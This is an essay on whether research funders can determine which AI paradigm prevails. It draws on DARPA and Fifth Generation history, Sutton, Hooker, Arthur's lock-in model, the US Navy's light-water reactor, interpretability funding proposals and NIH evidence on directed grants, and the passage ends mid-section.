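# Can funders decide which kind of AI wins? The evidence from past attempts

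## What it means for a funder to steer AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines able to reason, learn and understand language. Researchers have never agreed on one way to build them, and governments and foundations have several times funded one approach to favor it over others. In the 1980s, the Japanese government's Fifth Generation project backed programs written in formal logic. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later ran a program to make AI systems explain their outputs, and in recent years funders have paid researchers to work out what happens inside systems that even their makers don't fully understand.

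Whether funders' money can decide which kind of AI wins matters a good deal to people who worry about safety. If it can, a funder who wants AI that people can check could pay for that kind and expect it to win. Otherwise, the funder has to aim for something more modest, such as better tools for examining whichever kind wins.

### Three ways to build an AI system

An AI paradigm is a general way of building AI systems, along with its methods, tools, hardware and research community. Three paradigms matter most here, and a small example of each shows how they differ.

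The first example is a logic program. In logic programming, a program is a set of logical statements, and running it means deriving conclusions from them. This one has two facts and a rule:

```
parent(ann, ben).
parent(ben, cara).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

X, Y and Z stand for anyone, the sign ":-" means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". So the last line says that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. When a user asks whether Ann is Cara's grandparent, the computer finds the rule whose conclusion fits the question, puts Ann in for X and Cara in for Z, and looks for a Y that satisfies both conditions. Ben does, so the answer is yes, and the steps form a proof anyone can follow.

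An expert system applies rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, had about 500 of them. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one rule both as code and in English. Roughly, if a bacterium is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, MYCIN concludes with strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. This strength is called a "certainty factor" and ranges from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the doctor is unsure about one of the conditions, MYCIN weakens the conclusion accordingly. The program works backward from what it needs to establish, selecting the relevant rules and asking the doctor for any information they cannot supply. The doctor can type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see what led to an earlier conclusion.

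Logic programs and expert systems both belong to symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols and rules that people can read. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, called weights, on the connections between simple units. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and converts the sum *s* into an output between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). If two signals of 1 arrive over weights of 2 and −0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the unit's output is about 0.82. A reader can't tell from those two weights what the unit is for.

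*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a network trained on family relationships, which makes it easy to compare with the grandparent rule. The facts came from two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to activate the units standing for the right people. Training began with small random weights. The procedure measured how far the outputs were from the right answers, calculated how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusted all the weights to reduce it. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts in the two trees, the network also got the remaining four right. The sizes of its layers imply 576 weights between units. No single weight or tidy group of weights is the rule for aunts,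 which a logic program could state in a few lines.

### Two kinds of legibility

A system is legible if people can read and check its reasons for acting. The grandparent program and the MYCIN rule are legible because someone wrote the reasons down and the machine runs what they wrote. Each rule can also stand alone. Van Melle notes that MYCIN's builders could add, delete or change a rule without drastically affecting the rest.

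Even so, a MYCIN rule links a set of findings to a diagnosis without giving the medical reasons for the link. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a Stanford report, examines this gap. A doctor can easily read the *Bacteroides* rule but still has to look elsewhere to judge whether 0.6 is a sensible number. Predicting what hundreds of rules will do together is also far harder than reading one.

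A neural network can only be legible by inspection, meaning someone must study it after training and work out what its parts do. This sometimes works with a tiny network. Rumelhart and colleagues drew the weights from the 24 people to six units in the next layer, and found that one unit mostly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. But they already knew the family trees, so they knew what to look for, and they had shrunk every weight slightly after each change to make the result easier to interpret.

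The network is hard to inspect for the same reason that it can make sensible guesses about cases outside its training. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986), a companion paper on the same task, explains that each concept is a pattern of activity across many units, so a change to the weights that teaches the network about one concept also alters what it has stored about similar ones. This lets the network apply what it has learned to new cases, but it also means that an inspector cannot check one piece of knowledge separately, as one can with a rule.

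Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is the dominant paradigm in December 2026, and all the leading general-purpose systems rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of such models as "poorly understood". In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted about 494,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. Research spread more evenly across the topics until around 2012, then began to concentrate again. They tentatively attribute the renewed concentration to deep learning crowding out other subjects.

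Researchers disagree about how unreadable these networks are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued that researchers had been misreading them. His example, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, was a unit in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats. The unit had seemed hopelessly tangled, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cars and cats share. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim. Even if Cammarata is right, someone still has to fund the work of inspecting the networks.

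### The levers a funder can pull

Funders have five main ways to steer AI: directed grants, equipment, tests, community-building and withdrawing money. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a history of US government support for the field, includes examples of all five.

A directed grant pays only for work on a topic or method that the funder has chosen. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started a program on understanding speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and committed $3 million a year to it for five years. His advisers set the target of a system that could handle 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people, but they left the method open. Most speech researchers were supplying their programs with grammar and context, but James and Janet Baker, graduate students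 at Carnegie Mellon University, used only the statistics of which sounds and words follow one another. Their system soon began to outperform its competitors. A funder can therefore choose the subject of research and still have little control over which paradigm benefits.

Funding equipment can also favor one kind of AI, though less noticeably. In 1965 DARPA raised its support for Stanford, which then upgraded its computers and launched five large AI projects. A general-purpose computer helps everyone who can get time on it, but in the 1980s companies sold expensive computers designed around LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. A laboratory that owned one had good reason to continue working on symbolic AI.

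Setting a test means fixing a task, the data and the scoring so that teams can compare their results. After DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, it held yearly evaluations with the US government's standards bureau. Groups without DARPA contracts, including AT&T and Cambridge University, also took part, and all the participants quickly adopted the techniques that did best. So a test can influence people the funder doesn't pay. The National Research Council says the evaluations may also have narrowed the range of approaches tried.

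A funder can also build a community. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 toward the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College where many of AI's founders met. From 1962 DARPA spent far more, supporting centers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and later Stanford, whose graduates carried AI research to other universities. Building a community is slow, but trained people stay in a field long after a grant ends.

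Finally, a funder can stop paying. The speech program ended in an argument over whether its systems had met the target, because nobody had settled the details of testing in advance. DARPA dropped the five-year continuation that Roberts had planned. In 1973 a skeptical British review by the mathematician James Lighthill raised doubts in Washington as well. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt laboratories that had committed to it, such as the Stanford Research Institute.

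### Four outcomes that people confuse

When someone credits a funder with having steered AI, the claim may be about any of four things:

- **Movement:** researchers switch to the approach the funder favors.
- **Progress:** the approach gets better, because of the money.
- **Adoption:** people outside research start using it.
- **Displacement:** it beats a rival that would otherwise have won.

Only displacement counts as steering which paradigm wins. The other three are worth having, and may be all that a funder wants, but a funder can achieve any of them without displacement.

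Expert systems produced movement, progress and adoption on a large scale, yet deep learning is the paradigm behind today's leading systems. Stanford's DENDRAL project, begun in 1965 with early money from NASA and later support from DARPA, worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, and for some classes of molecule it rivaled expert chemists. By the late 1970s expert systems were highly fashionable in AI research. Companies bought them too, and the National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use, with expert systems making up about 70% of the commercial AI market in North America.

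The same figures show that a claim about which kind of AI won needs a date, because expert systems were ahead by sales in 1997. The claim also needs a named rival. A funder who shifts effort from expert systems to logic programming has changed the course of symbolic AI, but has not moved AI as a whole away from symbolic methods.

A funder can also change when a paradigm wins without changing which one wins. Suppose one paradigm would have won in 2015, and a funder's money makes it win in 2010 instead. The funder has changed history, perhaps a great deal, since five years may make the difference in whether safeguards are ready in time. But because the winner is the same, this counts as progress rather than displacement.

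### Why the evidence is hard to read

To show displacement, one has to know what would have happened without the funder's action, which nobody can observe. Medical researchers get around this by giving a treatment to some patients and not to others, but there was only one AI field in 1983, with no unfunded equivalent to compare it with. There have also been few large attempts, perhaps a dozen since the 1950s, and they differ in country, decade, budget and aim.

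The cases people remember are unrepresentative too. A program gets into the histories by failing expensively or by leading to a famous product, while one that paid for decent work and changed little is forgotten. The histories are also slanted. The National Research Council drew mostly on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI research centers, and made little use of funders' own records. People whose field grew up on DARPA's money are not neutral witnesses, though they may well be right that the money was decisive.

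Funders also tend to back what is already growing, and this may be the hardest problem. A program officer who reads the journals and listens to good advisers will fund approaches that look promising, and many of those would have grown anyway. Zhou and colleagues found that, across three decades, countries were more likely to become specialists in an AI topic if they were already strong in topics that the same researchers tend to work on. A government that launches a program close to its existing strengths can therefore expect growth even if the program does nothing, and anyone who simply compares before and after will credit the program with all of it.

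The best substitute for a control group is usually people the funder did not pay. IBM provides evidence on both sides. It had helped launch AI in the 1950s, but around 1960 an internal report strongly opposed broad support for the field, which suggests that industry would not have built what DARPA built from 1962 on. When DARPA abandoned speech recognition in the 1970s, however, IBM carried on and made important contributions, which suggests that the research could survive without government money. But DARPA still had some influence on IBM, because the Bakers had developed their statistical method at Carnegie Mellon, a main contractor in DARPA's speech program, and took it to IBM when they finished their doctorates in 1975.

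## Three views of what funders can do

With so few past cases, people who have thought about steering AI disagree about what funders can achieve. Some believe that cheaper computing, available hardware and commercial demand determine which paradigm wins, whatever funders prefer. Others think that early support can tip a close contest, and that the result can last for decades. A more modest view is that funders can't pick the winner but can pay people to understand it, which firms have too little reason to do.

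### Computing power, hardware and markets

The best-known argument against steering AI comes from Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which doesn't discuss funding policy. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computing power far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. The reason is the falling price of computing. A researcher's computers stay much the same during a typical project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add what people know about the problem. But if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, and a method that can use all of it overtakes one that relies on built-in knowledge.

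Sutton argues that in four fields, building in human knowledge helped at first, then progress leveled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale. In chess, most researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of possible moves with special hardware. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods, such as the Bakers', outperformed programs that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to detect edges and simple solid shapes, then replaced them with neural networks that learn which features to detect.

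Sutton's argument is bad news for a funder who wants legible AI, because he expects systems that rely on hand-written knowledge, as MYCIN does, to lose. But his distinction is not between symbolic programs and neural networks. The grandparent program also searches for its answer, and search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. Image-recognition networks still contain some human design, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across a picture. His argument therefore leaves room for a legible approach that improves as computers do, though a funder would have to find one.

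Sutton assumes that the better method wins in the end, but Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that it may not. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its time, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field took decades more to accept them, largely because the hardware was unsuitable. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and many of these multiplications are independent, so they can be done at the same time. A standard processor does only a few at once, but graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and animation, can do thousands. In 2012 one team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognize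 cats, and a year later another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Video game buyers had paid for the hardware that deep learning needed, which no AI funder had planned. Funders had supported parallel machines in the 1980s, including the Connection Machine, which received DARPA money, and the computers of Japan's Fifth Generation project. But Hooker points out that these machines suited the languages of symbolic AI. The funders correctly expected AI to need parallel hardware but were wrong about which programs would use it best.

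If hardware matters this much, a rich enough funder could try to change it. Hooker calls for sustained public and private investment in hardware, because the more specialized chips become, the more it costs to pursue an unfashionable idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to chips optimized for the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers may neglect rivals such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps, because nobody makes efficient hardware for them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful. It argues that researchers who write software for a kind of chip that is still rare help create the market that leads manufacturers to develop it. Either way, research grants alone would probably not be enough. The funder would also have to pay for machines and for people to write software that runs well on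 them.

Some AI safety researchers conclude from this history that people with a problem to solve have to use the paradigm that works, even if they would prefer another. They cite computer vision in the 1980s, which many able people treated as applied mathematics, partly because mathematical solutions have attractive properties, and did not solve. They add that a new method can make most of the earlier techniques in its field obsolete. Someone who worried about AI safety in the late 2000s would have struggled to invent a technique that would still be useful today, but could have built datasets or trained researchers, and these would have lasted. So even people who deny that funding can determine which paradigm wins may think it can do some lasting good.

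The historical evidence for this position has gaps. Sutton chose the four fields, and in all of them researchers could agree on how to measure success, such as by games won, words recognized or objects identified. Computing power may matter less for aims that are harder to measure, such as legibility. Sutton's argument is also about the long run. Go took about 20 years longer than chess, and a funder who wants safeguards within ten years cares about what happens in the meantime.

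### Early support can tip a close contest

A paradigm can also win because people have already chosen it. Its users write software, train students and find out what works, which makes it more attractive to newcomers. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper that became a widely cited article in 1989, W. Brian Arthur showed mathematically how increasing returns can turn a small early advantage into a permanent one. His opening example is an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else joins it, but nobody could have predicted which side it would be.

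In the main model, people choose between two technologies, A and B, one person at a time. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. To each person a technology is worth some personal amount, plus a bonus for every earlier user:

```
value of A = personal value of A + bonus × number of A users
value of B = personal value of B + bonus × number of B users
```

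Each person picks whichever is worth more at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose A and B are two approaches to AI, and the bonus is 0.5 per user. Half the researchers prefer A by 10 units, and the other half prefer B by 10. A researcher will choose the other approach over their favorite once it leads by more than 20 users, because its extra users are then worth more than 10 (20 × 0.5 = 10). Until then, everyone picks their own favorite, so the lead goes up or down by one at random with each new researcher. Eventually, one approach gets more than 20 users ahead by chance. Everyone after that chooses the leader, which makes its lead larger. With these numbers, the outcome is settled after about 440 researchers on average, and each approach has a 50% chance of winning.

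If a funder pays a subsidy worth 4 units to anyone who chooses A, researchers who preferred B by 10 now prefer it by only 6, so they choose A once it leads by more than 12. Those who preferred A by 10 now prefer it by 14, so they choose B only once it leads by more than 28. By the standard formula for random walks, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 69%. Once A leads by 13, every newcomer chooses it. After eight more newcomers its lead is 21, and the funder can end the subsidy because that lead is large enough to hold without it.

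Starting late is far more expensive. If B already leads by 200 users, that lead is worth 100 units to the next researcher. Someone who prefers A by 10 would still find B better by 90, and would need a subsidy of more than 90 to choose A. Someone who prefers B by 10 would need more than 110. The subsidy of 4 that earlier moved the odds by 19 percentage points would now change no one's choice. Paying only A's natural supporters would not reverse the contest, because B's supporters would keep arriving and the lead would stay around 200.

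Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favorite should "tilt" the process toward it at the start. He also warned against trying to keep two competing technologies in balance by helping the one that has fallen behind, because a small subsidy would not revive it and a large one could drive out the leader.

This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that a funder could steer AI, but the choice is cheapest to influence early on, when the funder knows least about which technology will turn out better. Arthur acknowledged this problem, citing the dispute over subsidies for solar energy.

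Lock-in also depends on the bonus being positive. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. When popularity lowers a technology's value in this way, newcomers tend to choose whichever technology is less popular, and the competitors end up sharing the market. They can also share it if additional users eventually stop adding benefits. In AI research, popularity seems to both help and hurt an approach. A popular approach has better software and more trained people, but researchers also make its easy discoveries first, which gives ambitious researchers a reason to look elsewhere. Arthur left open whether his results applied to any part of the real economy.

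The model also keeps the personal value of each technology fixed, whereas Sutton argues that computing power changes it enormously. Suppose B leads by 200, and cheaper computing then makes A worth 130 units more to everyone. Someone who preferred B by 10 now prefers A by 120, which outweighs the 100 they would gain by following the crowd, so even B's natural supporters switch without a subsidy. Sutton and people who believe in tipping therefore disagree partly about how far apart methods end up in quality. If the gap is large, a head start won't save the worse method, but if it is small, a head start may decide the result.

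The winner's quality today doesn't show which of these happened. Arthur's example is steam cars, which lost to gasoline cars after one or two gasoline designs pulled temporarily ahead between 1896 and 1898. Engineers then spent decades improving gasoline engines. Arthur cites research suggesting that steam might have been the better choice if it had received the same attention. Similarly, some of deep learning's superiority today must come from the money and talent it has attracted since it took the lead, but that can't explain how it took the lead. In chess, too, the winning approach beat the one most researchers had been working on.

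### The US Navy's reactor

The most useful real example of tipping is nuclear power, where a government customer made a large early choice and an industry followed. A reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat. Most designs need a coolant to carry the heat away and a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Its main rivals used gas as the coolant and graphite as the moderator, or used heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron.

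Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) uses this history to illustrate the theory of increasing returns. Light water came to dominate the market for power stations despite its reputation as the inferior technology. Cowan attributes this to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines. Light water therefore had a head start when a civilian market appeared, and by the time its rivals were ready it was hard to displace.

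According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and light water succeeded largely for reasons outside the technology itself. The article relies on Cowan for that explanation, so it is not independent support.

Better evidence comes from how utilities bought their reactors. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold some plants "turnkey", meaning ready to run at a fixed price. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that both companies lost heavily on the 14 turnkey plants. But the low prices persuaded many utilities that nuclear power was cheap, and they ordered more plants without the fixed price. Utilities had ordered most of today's plants before anyone knew what the first commercial ones actually cost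 to build and operate. Light water reactors therefore gained most of their lead before buyers could compare their true cost with the alternatives.

This fits Arthur's model well, since early orders mattered more than proven merit. It also makes the Navy's influence harder to judge, because private companies in effect subsidized light water themselves by taking losses on turnkey plants. Di Nucci's *From Military to Early Civilian Applications* attributes light water's early success to close integration between industry and government, which makes their effects hard to separate. Westinghouse had built the reactor for the Navy's first nuclear submarine, so its commitment to light water probably owed something to Navy money, but nobody knows what the two companies would have sold without that money.

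The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of such stories, complain in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people confuse three claims. The mildest is that an early choice has lasting effects, which may be harmless. A stronger claim is that the choice turned out worse than some alternative, though nobody could have known this at the time. The strongest is that people ended up with the worse option even though a better one was available and they had enough information to choose it. Liebowitz and Margolis think only the strongest claim shows that a market has failed, and that it is very hard to establish.

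By this standard, the case against light water is weak. If utilities had no real cost figures, they could not have known that another design was better. *Path dependence*, a 2011 post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, grants a reasonable case for lock-in in nuclear power but asks whether the choice was a bad one. That is hard to answer because no rival received as much development, and comparing a mature technology with a neglected one shows little about what the neglected one could have become.

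To steer a technology, however, a funder only needs early choices to have lasting effects, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that they very often do. The funder doesn't need to show that the wrong reactor won. But by their argument, if a subsidy tips people into a clearly worse technology, anyone who could profit from the better one has a motive to organize a switch. A funder's choice is therefore more likely to last if it was about as good as the alternatives. In a later survey, *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets had locked in inferior products, but added that less is known outside markets. That caveat applies to a navy choosing a submarine engine, since its decision is far removed from a private market.

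The reactor case is good evidence that a large early customer can influence which technology an industry adopts, and that the influence can last. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the developers of Nuward, a French reactor that also uses light water, decided to redesign it around proven components after talking to customers. One start-up gave up developing its own reactor and turned to reprocessing spent fuel for the owners of light-water plants.

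The Navy case is a limited model for an AI funder, though. The Navy was not trying to choose the world's power stations, so its success is weak evidence on whether a funder can pick a winner deliberately. It was also buying working machines for its own use, year after year, which is a much stronger commitment than a five-year research program.

### Paying for what firms neglect

People who hold the third view have given up on choosing the paradigm. They reason that a firm pays for research if it is worth more to the firm than it costs, but the benefits of understanding how AI systems work spread far beyond that firm. Competitors can read the published results, regulators can write better rules, and the public has fewer accidents, though the firm earns no revenue from any of this.

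Suppose a study of how language models store facts would cost $10 million and be worth $30 million in total to everyone who builds, uses or regulates them. If the firm considering the study would gain only $6 million, it will turn it down, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost by $20 million. A funder who offered a little over $4 million could change the firm's mind. If the firm stood to gain $12 million, it would pay for the study anyway, and a grant would only save it money. The argument therefore justifies funding research that is worth doing and that firms would leave undone, which may be much less than all research on understanding AI.

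Caleb Watney, co-founder of a think tank called the Institute for Progress, made this case to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (2023). He pointed out that language models had become much more capable without equivalent advances in interpretability, security or fairness. He blamed market failures, since companies naturally spend less time on a general understanding of how models make decisions than on finding commercial uses for them. He wanted the government to map what happens inside advanced AI systems, in an effort as large as the Human Genome Project.

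Watney admitted that the comparison isn't perfect, and the differences are important. The human genome stayed the same while scientists worked on it, and everyone could tell when they had finished. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and researchers have no agreed definition of a complete explanation. An interpretability project could spend just as much and end up with a detailed map of a model that nobody uses any more. At most, the methods and the people who know how to use them would last.

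In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* added an argument about timing. AI companies had predicted that it could take five to ten years to understand the insides of models reliably, while some forecasters expected systems with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. If both were right, governments would have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understood and holding them back. The memo recommended grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy interpretability tools once they existed. It acknowledged that the field faced some skepticism and that safety would also need other methods.

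One objection is that firms already pay for interpretability. The memo itself lists work by leading AI companies, which have their own reasons to do it, since a company that can find out why its model gives wrong answers can sell a better model. So the claim that firms neglect the field can only mean that they do less than would be worthwhile for everyone, and nobody has measured how much less. Firms seem most likely to neglect work that doesn't improve their products, which might include checking whether a published explanation is correct or building tools that let outsiders examine a competitor's model. A funder who supports whatever interpretability researchers find exciting could easily end up paying for work that a company would have done the next year.

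Access is a problem too, because people outside the leading companies often can't afford the computers they need and may not be able to see inside the best models. Watney therefore proposed publicly funded computing for academics, research into ways of sharing models safely, and joint funding with companies and foundations. He thought existing grants were often far too small to shape research. For example, OpenAI had started a program of grants for defensive security work worth $1 million in total, which he called too small by orders of magnitude.

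Some of these proposals would do more than improve understanding of whichever paradigm wins. The Federation of American Scientists also wants US agencies to prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, and to count poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. In Arthur's model this preference would be a subsidy for interpretable AI, and it's the kind of influence the Navy had as a customer. Its effect would depend on how much AI the government buys compared with everyone else, and on whether officials can tell which systems are more interpretable. The federation concedes that ranking systems by interpretability is difficult at present.

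### Four points in dispute

People who hold these views disagree about facts as well as theory, and four of their disagreements can be compared with the historical record.

The three views differ first on whether researchers follow money. In the model, a subsidy of 4 helps A only if someone who would have chosen B switches to A. A real researcher may take the grant, describe existing work in the funder's vocabulary and carry on as before. If most do that, early support can't change which approach wins, and money for interpretability will buy less new research than the budget suggests. The key question is therefore whether people who receive directed grants change their work more than similar people who don't.

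A second dispute is over why Japan's Fifth Generation project, a big bet on one kind of AI, did not make logic programming the standard way to build AI. If Sutton is right, no funder could have saved an approach that relied so heavily on hand-written knowledge. Someone who believes in tipping can reply that the funder chose badly, and that the same money spent on neural networks in 1982 might have brought deep learning forward by many years. That is reasonable, but the same reply could be made about any failed program. It would be more convincing if the funded approach had at least held a large lead for a while, because that would show that the money had drawn researchers to it, even though it was the wrong approach.

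The apparent successes raise the opposite problem, because they might have happened without the funder. Speech recognition improved greatly after DARPA introduced shared tests, but computers were getting cheaper throughout, and IBM was paying for its own research. If companies would have made the same improvement a year or two later anyway, DARPA's money produced progress without causing displacement.

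The last question is whether funding research into how AI models work changes what anyone builds. Watney believes it can, because governments can only set standards that are technically possible to meet. If nobody can tell why a model refused a loan application, a law requiring an explanation achieves little. Supporters of differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, have a similar hope. But a company can read good research on how its model works and still release the next one unchanged. To show that the money made a difference, a funder would need to point to a design, a purchase or a rule that would have been different without the research.

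## Do researchers go where the money points?

A subsidy can change which of two technologies wins only if it changes someone's choices. The best measurements of how scientists respond to directed money come from medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, runs two kinds of competition. In open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything within the agency's mission, while in targeted calls, the NIH describes the research it wants and reserves money for it. One such call was for new technologies to study the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body.

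### The price of a small change of direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses NIH data to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work. NIH's calls are a fairer test than most programs because the agency does not seem to aim them at subjects that are already booming. Staff told Myers they use the calls to fund topics where the agency has no active grants. Congress sometimes asks for particular topics, but NIH tends to include these in broader calls. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, NIH requested a Zika vaccine in a call covering many dangerous bacteria and viruses.

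Myers first had to measure how far each call lay from a scientist's earlier work. He used an algorithm designed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of medical papers. It scores two documents by the topics they share, and rare topics count for more:

```
weight of a topic in a document = use of the topic × √(1 / how common the topic is)
similarity = sum over all topics of (weight in one document × weight in the other)
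```

If two documents share a topic that appears in one document out of 10,000, that topic adds 100 times as much to their similarity as an equally used topic that appears in one out of 100.

Myers illustrates the scale with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A closely related next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same animals. A project at an average distance would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a more distant one would be a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. These projects are spaced about one standard deviation apart (a common measure of how much a quantity varies). To an outsider, even the most distant one looks like the same line of work.

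Myers then modeled who applies. He paired roughly 140,000 scientists with the calls they could have entered, which gave about 20 million pairs. On average, about 5.5 in 10,000 pairs led to an application. In the model, the decision to apply depends on similarity, the money on offer and the number of rivals a scientist expects. A larger sum attracts more rivals, so ignoring them would make scientists look less interested in money than they are. To correct for this, Myers estimated each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and money alone, added up everyone else's chances to get the expected number of rivals, and then estimated the model again with that number included.

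In one version of the model, a call with one standard deviation more money attracted about 4 extra applications per 10,000 pairs, while a call one standard deviation closer to the scientist's past work attracted more than 17. The effect of similarity is concentrated among the closest scientists. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a short summary of the paper, being in the top 1% for similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

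Dividing one effect by the other gives the amount of money needed to change a researcher's direction. In the 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, Myers estimated that a move of one standard deviation would take four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. In the published abstract, Myers replaced these figures with the statement that a small change "requires a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The main result, the fourfold figure, is still in the published paper's online appendix.

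"In expectation" means the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A 20% chance of $300,000 is worth $60,000 in expectation. A funder could quadruple that by raising either the grant to $1.2 million or the chance of winning to 80%. A small program with few applicants can therefore be a stronger incentive than its budget suggests.

As a second piece of evidence, Myers found that applicants to targeted calls were more likely to win than applicants to open competitions. Their awards were also 8 or 9% larger than those in open competitions in the same area and year. If changing direction were effortless, more scientists would have applied to the targeted calls until these advantages disappeared. They presumably didn't because applying would have meant changing their work.

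### Who takes the money, and what they do with it

Myers concluded that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for high switching costs. In *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, Myers (2024) adds that targeted grants lead to at least as many publications as open ones, in journals that are about equally influential. NIH therefore seems to lose little by specifying a subject for its grants.

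This is less encouraging than it sounds for a funder who wants to steer a field, because the saving comes from who applies, and most applicants were already close to the subject. The funder gets good research on the chosen topic, but part of the apparent movement is existing specialists applying to a new program.

Scientists who do change direction seem to stick with it. Myers reports in his later slides on the published paper that the changes persist. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, reported from a draft of that paper that many scientists returned to their main interests once the award ended, but the slides are the better guide to Myers's final results.

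Researchers may also change how they describe their work more than they change the work. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared what researchers funded by the European Union and NIH promised with what they published. Strategic programs clearly changed which projects were funded, but their effect on the published research was more moderate. Some of the gap may exist because a plan to study patients can still depend on years of laboratory work. Even so, anyone who judges a program by its project titles will probably overestimate its influence.

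Changing the terms of a grant seems to influence only some researchers. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features and asked how each would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A junior researcher who will need a new job in three years can't risk a failed experiment, even on a five-year grant.

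Losing funding can also lead researchers to change topics. After tensions between the United States and China rose, American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues found it harder to get funding, according to *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026). They were also markedly more likely to change topics, and those who did lost less federal money than those who didn't. The scientists who switched may have been more adaptable to begin with, so changing topics may not be what protected their funding. A funder who withdraws money can drive researchers out of a subject without having much control over what they study next.

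*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that how much physicists had to learn to enter a new area affected how they redistributed their effort, and that collaborators mattered more the further a physicist moved from their specialty. A funder might therefore get more movement by paying for joint projects between newcomers and specialists than by offering newcomers larger grants. *Become a better you* (2021) tracked more than 14,000 physicists and found that those who changed direction most tended to gain most in scientific impact, though they did not publish more papers. This is only a correlation, and people may be more likely to move when they already have a promising idea.

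### From research to technology

Changing what scientists study is only one step toward changing which technology wins, because companies decide what to do with the results. Studies of patents show that public money leads to more inventions, but that many of them fall outside the area the funder intended.

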